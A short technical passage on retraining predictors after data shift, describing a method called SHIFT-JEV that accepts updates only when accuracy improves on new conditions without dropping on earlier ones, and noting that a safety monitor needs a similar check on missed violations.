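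Once engineers find that the data have changed, they can retrain the predictor and learn a new rule from fresh data. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models that choose between fixed options, is designed to accept an update only if it improves accuracy under the new conditions without reducing it under earlier ones. A safety monitor needs the same check on the number of violations that the predictor misses and the rule wrongly accepts as safe.
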